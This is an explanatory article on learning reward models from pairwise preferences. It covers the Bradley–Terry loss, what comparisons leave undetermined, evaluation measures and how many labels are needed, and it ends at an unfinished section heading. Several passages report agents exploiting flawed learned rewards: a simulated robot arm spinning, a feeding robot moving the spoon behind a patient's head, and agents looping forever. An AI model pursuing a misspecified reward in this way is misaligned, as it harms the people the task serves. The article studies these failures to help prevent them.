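# How many pairwise preferences it takes to learn a reward model over a low-dimensional continuous space

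## Fitting a reward function to comparisons

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward for what it does, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. A programmer can write the reward for a board game in one line, but other tasks are harder. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg, whose reward would have to be a formula over sensor readings. People can still tell which of two attempts went better. Preference-based reward learning uses these judgements to fit a function, the reward model, that gives every situation a number, so that preferred situations tend to receive higher numbers. The agent then uses the reward model in place of a hand-written reward.

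People's answers determine the cost of the procedure, because everything else runs on a computer. The contractors who worked for Christiano and colleagues took an average of 3 to 5 seconds to compare two short video clips, so a thousand answers would take roughly an hour. Experts' answers cost far more. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked practising attorneys for about 3,000 judgments of legal documents and valued their time at about 48,500 dollars, or about 16 dollars a judgment. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) still lists the need for many labelled preferences as an obstacle in robotics, healthcare and scientific experiments.

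It's worth knowing how many answers are enough, because with too few the learned reward may be wrong, and an agent trained on a wrong reward gets steadily better at the wrong thing. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) point out in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that even a perfect optimiser can do no better than the objective it optimises.

### Why comparisons and not scores

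A score out of 100 carries more information than a comparison, which carries a single bit, but people can often compare faster and more accurately than they score. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, ran seven tasks on a crowdsourcing platform, with 100 workers per task, and randomly assigned each worker to give numbers or compare pairs. They then subtracted the numbers to get comparisons and counted mistakes. In the later version of the study, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), comparing was faster in all seven tasks and less error-prone in six, so people evidently don't compare by scoring twice and subtracting. For judging the areas of circles, comparing had a 6% error rate and a median time of 98 seconds, against 17% and 181 seconds for scoring. The exception on accuracy was rating advertising taglines, where the error rate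 was 44% for comparing and 42% for scoring. Taglines have no correct answer, so "error" there meant disagreement between workers.

Comparisons also outperformed scores in recent studies of experts. In the study by Yang and colleagues, attorneys judged documents that a language model had written at three intended levels of quality. Their comparisons recovered the intended order with a mean rank correlation of 0.908, against 0.150 for scores on a detailed marking scheme, and took less than half the time. The quality levels were artificial, though, and a better marking scheme might have narrowed the gap. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had the same experts rate and compare the same Chinese paintings. The experts agreed with each other more when comparing, with a Kendall's W (which is 1 for identical rankings) of 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings.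 But the comparisons gave no absolute scale, so that had to come from the ratings.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025) extend that last point much further in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*. They prove that no algorithm that sees only comparisons between responses can reliably find the language model people like best, because choosing a model means trading a large gain on one prompt against a small loss on another, and "A beats B" doesn't show by how much. The standard method partly addresses this by inferring the size of a difference from how consistently people choose one side, but the inference is only as good as the assumption linking consistency to size.

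### States, segments and labels

A *state* is a point in a continuous space, described by $d$ numbers. For a cart that balances a pole, these might be the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and its rate of change, so $d$ would be 4. A *reward model* $\hat r$ is a function that assigns each state a number and should match the true reward $r^*$. A *label* records which of two options is preferred. The options may be single states or *segments*, short stretches of behaviour whose reward is the sum of the rewards of their steps. Knox and colleagues dispute that people judge segments by that sum. In their example, one car is about to hit a wall and another has just escaped with a scrape. The first has collected more reward so far, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

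The running example has $d = 2$ and single states. States fall uniformly on the unit square, and the true reward is

$$r^*(x) = 2 - 4\,|x_1 - 0.5|.$$

This is a ridge along the line $x_1 = 0.5$. The reward is 2 on the crest and falls linearly to 0 at the left and right edges. The second coordinate has no effect, but this isn't built into the learner. The rewards of random states are uniformly distributed between 0 and 2, so their mean is 1 and their standard deviation is $2/\sqrt{12}$, about 0.58.

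### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

Something has to connect numbers to answers. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace to Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry in 1952. It sets the probability that a person prefers state $a$ to state $b$ at

$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}.$$

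Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give each option a 50% chance of being preferred, a difference of 1 gives the higher-reward option a 73% chance, and a difference of 2 gives it an 88% chance. For segments, the two sums replace $r(a)$ and $r(b)$. The predictions depend only on the difference, so adding 5 to every reward doesn't change them. This is the mildest case of different rewards fitting the same labels equally well.

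To fit a reward model one looks for the function under which the observed answers are most probable. That is the same as minimising the sum of the negative logarithms of their probabilities, and for one label the term works out to

$$\text{loss} = \log\big(1 + e^{-(r(\text{winner}) - r(\text{loser}))}\big).$$

In the ridge example, state $a = (0.4, 0.7)$ has true reward 1.6 and state $b = (0.8, 0.2)$ has 0.8, so a labeller who follows the Bradley–Terry model prefers $a$ with probability $\sigma(0.8)$, about 69%. If the labeller prefers $a$ and a half-trained reward model gives 0.3 to $a$ and 0.5 to $b$, the difference is −0.2 and the loss is $\log(1 + e^{0.2}) \approx 0.80$. The slope of the loss with respect to $a$'s reward is minus the probability the reward model assigns to $b$ being preferred, here −0.55, and the slope for $b$'s reward is +0.55. A gradient descent step with learning rate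 0.5 raises $a$'s reward to 0.575 and lowers $b$'s to 0.225, which brings the difference to 0.35 and the loss down to 0.53.

A confident wrong prediction gets a push close to 1 and a confident right one a push close to 0, so training mostly corrects the pairs the model gets wrong. The loss stays above zero even when the model predicts the correct reward difference. If that difference is 0.8, the loss is 0.37 when the person answers $a$ and 1.17 when the person answers $b$, which happens 31% of the time, so the average is 0.62.

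*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that, given the full distribution of answers, minimising the loss brings the model's probabilities as close to the real frequencies of preference as the chosen family of reward functions allows. The gap is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, averaged over the pairs that people compared, so pairs that nobody compares don't count. If some reward function in the family matches the frequencies exactly, minimising the loss recovers them.

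### From a straight line to a small network

The simplest reward model is a linear one, $\hat r(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$. On the ridge, it orders exactly half of all pairs correctly, however many labels it is trained on. To see why, take any pair of states and reflect both through the centre of the square, so that $(x_1, x_2)$ becomes $(1 - x_1, 1 - x_2)$. The true rewards stay the same, but the difference between the two linear rewards changes sign. A linear model that orders the first pair correctly therefore orders the reflected pair wrongly, and both pairs are equally likely. By the same symmetry, slopes $(w_1, w_2)$ and $(-w_1, -w_2)$ have the same expected loss. Since the loss is convex in the slopes, their midpoint, with both slopes zero, does at least as well as either, so the best linear fit is a constant.

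A constant reward function has an average loss of $\log 2$, about 0.693, over random pairs. The true ridge has an average loss of about 0.623 on labels from the Bradley–Terry model. The difference is only 0.07 per label, which helps explain why a single label provides so little information.

A small fully connected network can represent curved reward functions, which a linear model can't. It passes the $d$ coordinates through a few layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of all the outputs of the previous layer, adds a constant and, in the common ReLU version, replaces a negative result with zero. A final weighted sum gives the reward. Gradient descent computes how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. Practitioners often use Adam, a variant that adjusts its step sizes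 automatically, as in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023).

Two hidden units are enough to write the ridge exactly:

$$r^*(x) = 2 - 4\max(0,\, x_1 - 0.5) - 4\max(0,\, 0.5 - x_1).$$

Training may not find those weights. Every weight in the network affects the reward over a large part of the square, so a label about $a$ and $b$ also shifts the reward at states near them. Without this sharing, learning a reward over a continuous space would require infinitely many labels.

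### Three measures of success

*Centred error* is the root mean square difference between the learned and the true reward after subtracting the average of each:

$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\Big[\big((\hat r(x) - \mathbb{E}\,\hat r) - (r^*(x) - \mathbb{E}\,r^*)\big)^2\Big]}.$$

The subtraction removes the arbitrary constant that comparisons can't determine. On the ridge, a constant reward model has a centred error of 0.58, the standard deviation of the true reward, so a model with an error near 0.58 has learned nothing about the sizes of reward differences.

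*Pairwise accuracy* is the share of new pairs that the learned reward orders the same way as the true reward $r^*$. It uses $r^*$ as the standard instead of new labels because labels are noisy. On the ridge, even $r^*$ would agree with only about 65% of them.

*Regret* is the true reward lost by acting on the learned reward. The agent faces some set of options and takes the one with the highest $\hat r$, and regret is the true reward of the best option minus that of the option taken. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, define it this way for an agent that picks one action in each situation, and average over situations. (Knox and colleagues use the same word for how far a segment departs from optimal decisions, which is a different quantity.)

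The measures can disagree wildly. Here are four reward models for the ridge, built by hand:

| Reward model | Centred error | Pairwise accuracy | Regret, any state in the square | Regret, choice of two random states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (ties broken at random) | 0.58 | 50% | 1.0 | 0.33 |
| One tenth of the true reward | 0.52 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| True reward, plus a false peak of height 3 in a corner patch of side 0.05 | 0.14 | 99.5% | 1.9 | 0.005 |
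| True reward within 0.05 of the crest, reversed slopes elsewhere (1.8 minus the true reward) | 0.99 | 19% | 0 | 0.49 |

The model with the false peak has very low centred error and nearly perfect accuracy, but it sends an agent that can go anywhere to the corner, where the true reward is almost zero. The model with reversed slopes gets four pairs in five wrong, yet it sends the same agent to the best state. If the agent can only choose between two random states, the model with the false peak does better. Regret therefore depends on which states the agent can reach, and a small error becomes more dangerous as the agent gets more options. The false peak covers a quarter of one percent of the square, so an agent with ten random options has at least one inside it about 2% of the time, while an agent with a thousand does 92% of the time.

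Luo and colleagues prove that regret is at most a constant times the cube root of the reward model's mean squared error, so halving this bound requires cutting the error by a factor of eight. If the best action usually beats the others by a clear margin, the exponent rises from one third towards 1, and an imperfect reward can still lead to nearly perfect choices. The theorem assumes a finite set of actions and situations drawn from a fixed distribution, so it does not cover an agent that can search a continuous square for the point with the highest reward.

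Most people report accuracy, since they can estimate it from held-out labels without knowing the true reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the reward model is fitted to compare behaviour but the agent then uses it for something else, and that this mismatch can produce poor policies. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make training a language model arbitrarily slow if it gives nearly equal rewards to the outputs that the language model currently produces, because the training signal then almost vanishes. They also prove that a much less accurate reward model can lead to faster training. Multiplying the rewards by ten would fix the second row of the table, but it wouldn't separate outputs whose rewards are close together relative to the rest of the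 scale.

How well accuracy predicts a reward model's usefulness for training also depends on which pairs are used to measure it. In the experiments of *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), accuracy on examples from the training set was a much better guide to which reward model would train the better language model than accuracy on a public benchmark, which correlated negatively with the outcome.

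## What comparisons leave undetermined

Reward models that clearly differ can fit the same labels equally well. This is called *underdetermination*. More labels often fix it, because each new answer rules out some of the candidates. But sometimes two rewards give the same probability to every possible answer to a certain kind of question, and then no number of answers of that kind will separate them. Statisticians call such a reward *partially identifiable*. Checking for this first avoids paying for labels that can't help.

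### The zero point and the scale

Adding a constant $c$ to every reward leaves the difference between two states' rewards unchanged, since $(r(a) + c) - (r(b) + c) = r(a) - r(b)$. Comparisons between single states therefore can't determine where zero is. The constant also cancels between two segments of $k$ steps each, because both sums of rewards rise by $kc$. It doesn't cancel if the segments differ in length, so those comparisons can help determine where zero is.

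A labeller who never makes mistakes reveals even less. Let $g$ be any strictly increasing function. Then

$$r(a) > r(b) \iff g(r(a)) > g(r(b)),$$

so the bent reward $g(r(x))$ fits every answer about single states as well as $r$ does. On the ridge, $g(t) = t^2/2$ leaves the edges at 0 and the crest at 2, but a state with a reward of 1 drops to 0.5. No error-free comparison of two states can detect this.

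Bradley–Terry noise removes that freedom. Solving the formula for the reward difference gives

$$\log \frac{P(a \succ b)}{1 - P(a \succ b)} = r(a) - r(b),$$

so anyone who knows how often people prefer $a$ also knows by how much $a$ is better. People would prefer the crest to a state with reward 1 about 73% of the time under the true ridge and 82% under the bent one. Asking the same question often enough would tell them apart.

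Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove in general that noisy comparisons leave less undetermined than perfect ones, but warn that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data. For example, if a labeller picks the better state with 90% probability on every pair, whatever the difference in reward, the frequencies again show only the order. And if the labeller follows $\sigma\big(\beta\,(r(a) - r(b))\big)$ with an unknown $\beta$, doubling $r$ and halving $\beta$ leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. The Bradley–Terry model fixes the scale of $r$ only because it assumes $\beta = 1$.

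The bending doesn't change which state an agent picks when outcomes are certain, but it can change the agent's choice when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose the agent can either take a state with reward 1.2 or toss a coin that puts it at the crest (reward 2) or the edge (reward 0). The coin toss has an average reward of 1, so the agent should take the certain state. Under the bent reward, the certain state has reward 0.72 and the coin toss still averages 1, so the agent chooses the coin toss.

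### Regions that no comparison connects

Suppose the middle strip of the square, with $x_1$ between 0.4 and 0.6, is off limits, and every label compares two states on the left of it or two states on the right. Now raise the whole right side:

$$r'(x) = r^*(x) \text{ on the left}, \qquad r'(x) = r^*(x) + c \text{ on the right}.$$

For a pair on the left, the rewards are unchanged, and for a pair on the right, $c$ cancels in the difference between them. The labels therefore don't determine how high the reward is on one side relative to the other.

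With $c = 2$, the worst state on the right gets a higher reward than the best state on the left, which gets 1.6. This reward model still has 100% accuracy on fresh pairs of the kind that was labelled, so a held-out test set of such pairs wouldn't reveal the problem. On pairs drawn from the two sides combined, its accuracy is 75%, because half of the pairs cross the strip and the model orders half of those wrongly.

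One pair that crosses the strip would determine $c$ if enough people answered it to estimate the probability. Two linked comparisons would also work, one between a state on the left and a third state, and one between that third state and a state on the right, because the two differences add up to the missing one.

In a continuous space, randomly drawn states never repeat, so a thousand labeled pairs involve two thousand different states, and no chain of comparisons links one pair to another. Only the network's shared weights connect them. How well a set of pairs connects the space is therefore a matter of degree and depends on which pairs someone chose to label. If no pair compares states across two separated sides of the space, a network trained on both sides will still produce some difference in reward between them, but its architecture and initial weights will have set that difference.

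### Reward moved between steps

Labels on segments only concern sums, and many different rewards can have the same sums. Suppose every labelled segment has two steps at equal distances on either side of the crest, one at $x_1 = u$ and the other at $x_1 = 1 - u$. Take $r'(x) = r^*(x) + 6(x_1 - 0.5)$. The extra reward over a segment is

$$6(u - 0.5) + 6\big((1 - u) - 0.5\big) = 0,$$

so no label can distinguish $r'$ from the true reward. But $r'$ has no ridge. It rises all the way from −3 at the left edge to 3 at the right edge, where the true reward is 0. An agent that goes to the highest point of $r'$ has a regret of 2, the worst possible.

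Moving reward between steps can also be completely harmless. Let the reward depend on a step from state $s$ to state $s'$, choose any function $\Phi$ of the state, and set

$$r'(s, s') = r(s, s') + \Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over a segment the intermediate terms cancel, and the sum changes by $\Phi(\text{last state}) - \Phi(\text{first state})$. If all episodes begin in the same state and $\Phi$ is zero wherever they end, every episode's total changes by the same amount. Comparisons of whole episodes can't detect the change, and the best behaviour remains the best. This is *potential shaping*, which Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999 as a way to speed up learning. (If later rewards count for less by a discount factor $\gamma$ per step, $\gamma\Phi(s')$ replaces $\Phi(s')$.)

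The reward that destroyed the ridge went undetected only because no labelled segment showed an agent staying at the right edge for two steps, although an agent can do this.

### Which ambiguities are harmless

Skalse and colleagues treat an ambiguity in the reward as harmless for a given purpose if every reward that fits the data gives the same result for that purpose. They apply this criterion to environments with finitely many states, a known discount factor and unlimited data, and work out exactly which changes to the reward cannot be detected from the data.

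Noisy comparisons leave little undetermined. If people compare stretches of behaviour of every length, Bradley–Terry probabilities determine the reward of every step that can occur. They also fix the zero point, because the log-odds of preferring a single step to an empty segment, whose sum is zero, equal the step's reward. If people compare only whole episodes from the start, the probabilities don't rule out potential shaping or determine the rewards of unreachable steps, but neither affects the best policy in that environment. Skalse and colleagues conclude that the ambiguity of most kinds of data is not a problem for finding an optimal policy. Noise-free comparisons are their notable exception, for the reason the coin toss illustrates.

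| Change to the reward | Comparisons that can't detect it | The best behaviour stays the same if |
|---|---|---|
| Add a constant everywhere | Pairs of equal length | All episodes last equally long |
| Multiply by a positive constant | Noise-free pairs | Always |
| Bend with an increasing function | Noise-free pairs of single states | The agent picks one state and chance plays no part |
| Raise one region | Pairs that stay within a region | The agent never has to choose between regions |
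| Potential shaping | Whole episodes from the same start | Always |
| Change the reward of unreachable steps | Any pairs from that environment | The environment doesn't change |

"Always" applies to an agent that finds the best policy exactly. Some agents choose actions at random, with higher-value actions more likely, and multiplying the reward changes how strongly they favour those actions.

The last row is a practical worry because people often learn a reward in a simulator and use it elsewhere. A real robot may well be able to take steps that were impossible in the simulator, and the network extrapolates the rewards for those steps.

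### When summed rewards lead to the wrong policy

Knox and colleagues prove by counterexample that the summed-reward preference model isn't identifiable in general. They call a preference model identifiable if, given unlimited labels on all pairs of segments of some fixed length, every reward function that minimizes the loss has the same optimal policies as the true one.

Even error-free comparisons of outcomes can fail to determine which action is better on average. For example, if a safe action gives 0 and a risky one gives either +11 or −10 with equal probability, the risky action is better by half a point on average. If the prize were +9 instead, the safe action would be better. In both cases, an error-free labeller would prefer the prize to the safe outcome and the safe outcome to the loss.

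Another counterexample involves no chance. An agent can either fail at once or take a two-step detour. Suppose, for illustration, that failing gives a reward of −3 and each detour step gives −1. The detour then totals −2 and is better than failing. If each detour step gave −2 instead, the detour would total −4 and failing would be better. Even without errors, comparisons of single steps show only that a detour step is better than the failing step, which is true in both cases.

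Noisy comparisons would let us learn that a detour step is better than failing by exactly 2, but not whether the agent should take the detour. Subtracting 2 from every reward makes a detour step worth −3 and failing worth −5. The differences stay the same, but the whole detour now totals −6, so the agent should fail. Whenever episodes can end at different times, the constant that comparisons can't detect determines whether the agent does best by finishing. If each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal, adding 2 makes that reward +1, and the agent does best by never arriving. Knox and colleagues report that this problem arose dramatically in their own experiments, and they suspect it is part of why researchers so often make all episodes equally long.

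With one-step segments, the labels don't depend on the discount factor either, so we can't infer from them how much the agent should value future rewards. Skalse and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the discount factor is known.

The two sets of theorems are consistent because they make different assumptions. Knox and colleagues compare segments of one fixed length, whereas Skalse and colleagues allow all lengths and treat a finished episode as continuing forever with a reward of zero. Because those zeros stay fixed, comparisons can reveal a constant $c$ added to the other rewards. If an episode ends after one step of a three-step segment, adding $c$ raises that segment's sum by $c$, while the sum of an unfinished segment rises by $3c$.

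### Regret in place of summed reward

Knox and colleagues propose that people judge how good the decisions in a segment were. Let $V^*(s)$ be the total reward that the best policy can expect from state $s$, and $Q^*(s, a)$ the total after taking action $a$ first and acting optimally from then on. Their regret for a segment is

$$\text{regret} = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big],$$

and the probability of preferring segment 1 is $\sigma(\text{regret}_2 - \text{regret}_1)$.

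The proof that this model is identifiable starts from the fact that regret is zero if every action in a segment is optimal and positive otherwise. The optimal segments are therefore exactly those at the top of the preference order. Any reward that reproduces all the preferences puts the same segments at the top. Those segments contain all the optimal actions, so the optimal policies are also the same. The proof doesn't require noise in the preferences, and it also covers the gamble, because the labeller prefers the risky action whenever it's the right decision, even if it turns out badly.

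To test whether summed reward or regret better describes people's preferences, Knox and colleagues taught subjects to drive a delivery van around a 10-by-10 grid, with rewards shown as dollar amounts. After dropping subjects who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The average loss on held-out preferences was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret. When they split the preferences into training sets of roughly 18 to 90, the regret model led to nearly optimal driving more often than the summed-reward model. With a few hundred preferences or more, both models always did.

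That supports regret as a description of these people in this task, though neither model predicts individual answers especially well. The regret model also assumes that people can recognise good decisions, which is doubtful in tasks they don't know well, and fitting it requires estimates of $V^*$ and $Q^*$ for each candidate reward. The choice between the two models makes no difference for comparisons between single states, as on the ridge. If choosing a state is the whole task, the regret of state $x$ is $2 - r^*(x)$, so the two models give identical probabilities.

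A reward learned from regret may also fail to transfer to a new environment. Suppose an action leads to one of two outcomes with equal probability. Rewards of 10 and 0 for the outcomes give the same $Q^*$ as 5 and 5, and hence the same regret. In an environment where the first outcome always happens, the two rewards can make different actions optimal. For rewards that depend on where a step ends up, Skalse and colleagues prove that if the data depends only on $Q^*$, as regret-based labels do, the learned reward can be practically anything wherever the new environment behaves differently.

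Most practitioners still fit summed rewards, and this usually works. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation. If people's preferences follow regret but the learner assumes they follow summed reward, the fitted function approximates the *optimal advantage*, $Q^*(s, a) - V^*(s)$. This is zero for the best action in every state and negative for all others, so an agent that uses it as a reward still acts optimally.

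In practice the fitted maximum isn't exactly zero in every state, and small errors can add up. If some loop of steps has a positive learned total, the agent can circle forever, and if every loop has a negative total, it heads for an exit. In 75 of 1,080 training runs on 90 small grid worlds, treating the fitted function as a reward performed differently from taking the action with the highest fitted value. The sign of the best loop's total predicted which would do better in 73 of those 75 runs. Extending the training segments to include the zero-reward steps after an episode ends brought the maxima closer to zero but didn't remove the bias.

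### A misplaced ridge that fits 20 labels

More labels would fix the misplaced ridge. Suppose a labeller answers 20 random pairs without mistakes, and a candidate reward matches the true ridge except that its crest is moved to $x_1 = 0.7$. The candidate orders a pair wrongly exactly when the average of the two first coordinates lies between 0.5 and 0.7. This happens for 32% of random pairs, so the candidate gets about six of the 20 labels wrong.

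A flexible model can fit those six contradicted pairs without moving the crest back, by making a small dent at the loser of each pair, deep enough to bring its reward below the winner's. A ReLU network can make a diamond-shaped dent with five extra units, four to measure the distance from the centre and one to set the dent to zero beyond its rim. If each dent extends 0.01 from its centre along each axis, together they cover about a tenth of one percent of the square and will rarely touch another labelled state.

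The dented model predicts all 20 labels and orders about 68% of new pairs correctly. An agent that follows it to the crest gets a true reward of 1.2, which is a regret of 0.8. Gradient descent would probably not produce such neat dents, but it could bend or tilt the crest more gently with much the same effect.

The ambiguity comes as much from the model's flexibility as from the shortage of labels. If the learner could only produce straight ridges of the right shape and had to find just the position of the crest, a crest wrongly placed at 0.7 would agree with all of 20 random error-free labels about once in 2,200 tries. A crest at 0.55 would agree with all 20 only 14% of the time.

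As labels accumulate, the wrong ridge needs more dents, about 640 to fit 2,000 labels, while the true ridge needs none. A test on fresh pairs also shows immediately that the ridge is wrong. With Bradley–Terry noise, predicting every training label isn't a good sign, because the true ridge would get about seven of the 20 labels wrong.

### Features that only correlate with the reward

Fresh pairs help only if they come from states the agent will visit. Suppose all labelled states had $x_1 < 0.5$. The function $4x_1$ equals the true ridge in that half, so it would have perfect accuracy on any number of fresh pairs from there. An agent that could leave that half would maximize $4x_1$ by moving to the right edge.

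*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) reports the same failure in simulated robots. In one task, a robot arm brings a spoon to a patient's mouth. The spoon approached from the front in nearly all the training examples, and the network learned to reward a lower signed distance between spoon and mouth. Because that distance is negative past the mouth, the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

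They started from a policy trained on the true reward and made it act at random between 0% and 100% of the time, which produced both good and bad behaviour. They used the true reward to label every pair of trajectories without error, which gave 780, 7,140 and 52,326 labels from 40, 120 and 324 trajectories. They trained a network with two hidden layers on the labels, trained a new policy on the network's reward for a million steps, and averaged over three seeds. The test pairs came from 60 separate trajectories.

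| Task | Labels | Accuracy on test pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 780 | 93.9% | 4% | 83% |
| Reaching a target | 52,326 | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 780 | 89.1% | 6% | 99% |
| Feeding | 52,326 | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 780 | 86.9% | 0% | 97% |
| Scratching an itch | 52,326 | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the failed policy a higher total than the policy trained on the true reward, so poor policy training can't explain these results. In the reaching task, the totals were 45.0 and 3.4. Fast rotation went with slightly higher reward in the training data, so the network gave it a small positive weight, and the arm learned to fold up and spin. It spun much faster than in any training trajectory, so a weight that had hardly affected the learned reward on the training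 data now dominated it.

Tien and colleagues then varied the inputs. Removing features that don't affect the true reward, such as joint velocities, greatly improved reaching. It didn't help feeding, where the reward model misused the distance to the mouth, which does affect the true reward. Hiding the food particles from the reward model cut the success rate in feeding from 97% to 4%, although a policy trained on the true reward did fine without seeing them. In the scratching task, the network had all the necessary measurements but never learned what counts as a scratch. Performance rose sharply once the researchers added an input that indicates when scratching occurs.

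The large label counts are a little misleading because labels grew 67-fold between the smallest and largest sets, while trajectories grew only eightfold. Error-free labels on all 52,326 pairs of 324 trajectories amount to a ranking, which contains about 2,240 bits. So the study doesn't show that 52,326 labels on independent behaviour would fail, and feeding did improve a lot with more data. The problem was milder in HalfCheetah, where a simulated animal runs and the reward depends almost entirely on its forward speed. There, the learned reward was badly wrong only with the smallest set of 780 labels.

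Tien and colleagues ran a preliminary test of collecting labels on the new policy's own behaviour, which ought to help because it would bring spinning arms into the training set. They added ten trajectories from the latest policy in each of 50 rounds, and performance remained poor. They tried only one such scheme, so this is weak evidence against the idea.

Later theory supports the general finding. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) prove that a sufficiently low expected test error guarantees low regret, but that a reward model with low error on its data can still produce a policy with large regret. They attribute this mainly to the shift in behaviour during policy training. A small false peak like the one in the corner of the square barely raises the average error, so the expected error must be very low to rule one out.

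Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, tested the extreme case, in which the correlation is perfect. A simulated robot had to handle the larger of two cubes, and in training the larger cube always had the same colour. Size and colour explained every label equally well, so the preference labels alone couldn't show which one mattered. Which one the network used depended on the task and the form of the input. When the researchers swapped the colours, the accuracy of a standard Bradley–Terry model that received the robot's state as numbers fell from 98% to 54% on picking up the cube, but only from 100% to 98.7% on pushing it. With camera images as input, accuracy on pulling fell from 100% to 5%.

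Increasing the labels per task from 200 to 2,000 improved the standard methods only marginally. To address this, Hwang and colleagues attached a reason to each label, such as "the cube is larger", and trained the network so that the part of its representation matching the reason accounts for the preference. When they trained on picking and placing together with 1,000 labels per task, this raised accuracy on picking with swapped colours from 60% to 82%, and with 2,000 labels it reached 91%. The reasons were generated automatically and were always correct, which real people's wouldn't be. With four tasks, the advantage on picking shrank, with 77% accuracy against the standard model's 71%, and the standard model did better on pulling, with 91% against 86%.

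## Estimating how many labels are needed

Counting labels is easiest for a finite list of items and a labeller who never makes mistakes. A list of $n$ items has $n!$ possible orders, and $q$ answers can distinguish at most $2^q$ of them. A method that always finds the right order therefore needs at least

$$\log_2(n!)$$

answers in the worst case, which is about 8,530 for 1,000 items. Merge sort, which sorts two halves of the list and then merges them, never needs more than 8,977, so the bound is nearly attainable. The cost per item rises slowly with the length of the list, and 2,000 items need at least 19,053 answers.

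Merge sort chooses each question based on earlier answers. Choosing pairs at random is far less efficient, because only a direct comparison can settle the order of two neighbours in the ranking. On average, random selection would need about 499,000 of the 499,500 possible pairs to include every pair of neighbours.

A continuous space has infinitely many states, so we cannot rank them all. The rest of the calculation therefore estimates how many labels it takes to reduce the centred error to a given level.

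### How much one label reveals

Suppose many people compare the same two states, whose true rewards differ by $\Delta$, and a share $P = \sigma(\Delta)$ of them prefer the first. Each answer carries an amount of information about $\Delta$ equal to

$$P(1 - P).$$

This is the Fisher information, the curvature of the expected Bradley–Terry loss. After $n$ answers, the estimate of $\Delta$ has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n P(1-P)}$.

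The information is highest, at 1/4, when the two states are equally good. A hundred answers about such a pair give a standard error of 0.2, and 400 answers give 0.1. When people compare the crest of the ridge with its edge, $\Delta$ is 2 and the information is 0.105, so the same precision takes 2.4 times as many answers.

Near ties are therefore the best pairs for measuring a difference but the worst for finding out which state is better. If $\Delta$ is 0.05, even 400 answers leave its sign in doubt. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) uses this to prove that if all the questions may concern a single nearly tied pair, no number of labels polynomial in the inverse of the permitted error guarantees the right order. The result holds for Bradley–Terry noise and for any other noise that makes answers approach a coin toss as the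 difference goes to zero.

### A rule of thumb for models with p parameters

Let the reward model be a weighted sum of $p$ known features of the state, $\hat r(x) = \sum_k w_k \phi_k(x)$, with no constant term because comparisons can't determine one. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the features over random states. The difference between the features of two independent random states then has covariance $2\Sigma$. If most answers are close to even, $N$ labels carry this much information about the weights:

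$$N \cdot \tfrac{1}{4} \cdot 2\Sigma = \tfrac{1}{2} N \Sigma.$$

For large $N$, the covariance matrix of the fitted weights is the inverse of this, $2\Sigma^{-1}/N$. An error $e$ in the weights causes a squared centred error of $e^\top \Sigma e$, and averaging over $e$ gives

$$\text{squared centred error} \approx \operatorname{trace}\big(\Sigma \cdot 2\Sigma^{-1}/N\big) = \frac{2p}{N}.$$

So an error of 0.2 takes about 50 labels per parameter, an error of 0.1 takes 200, and halving the error takes four times as many. Neither the dimension $d$ nor the choice of features appears in the formula. But the rule assumes that some choice of weights reproduces the true reward, that $N$ is much larger than $p$, and that the pairs are random.

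Uneven answers slightly increase the number of labels needed. On the ridge, the average information per random pair is 0.217 instead of 0.25, which adds about 15%. The increase can be larger for particular parameters. If only the height of the ridge is unknown, the most useful pairs are those with large differences, which also have the most uneven answers. Reaching an error of 0.1 then takes about 283 labels instead of 200.

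The rule also covers a finite list in which every item has its own reward. For 1,000 items, $p$ is 999, so a centred error of 0.1 takes about 200,000 noisy labels, against the 8,530 error-free answers that might be enough for a perfect ranking. Cleverer statistics can't improve much on this. Luo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ranking with Heterogeneous Effect*, quote a lower bound from *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, by which no method can bring the squared error over $n$ items below the order of $n/N$ in the worst case. (The bound weights the errors by how often people compare each pair.)

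### Linear rewards and the cost of a wide reward range

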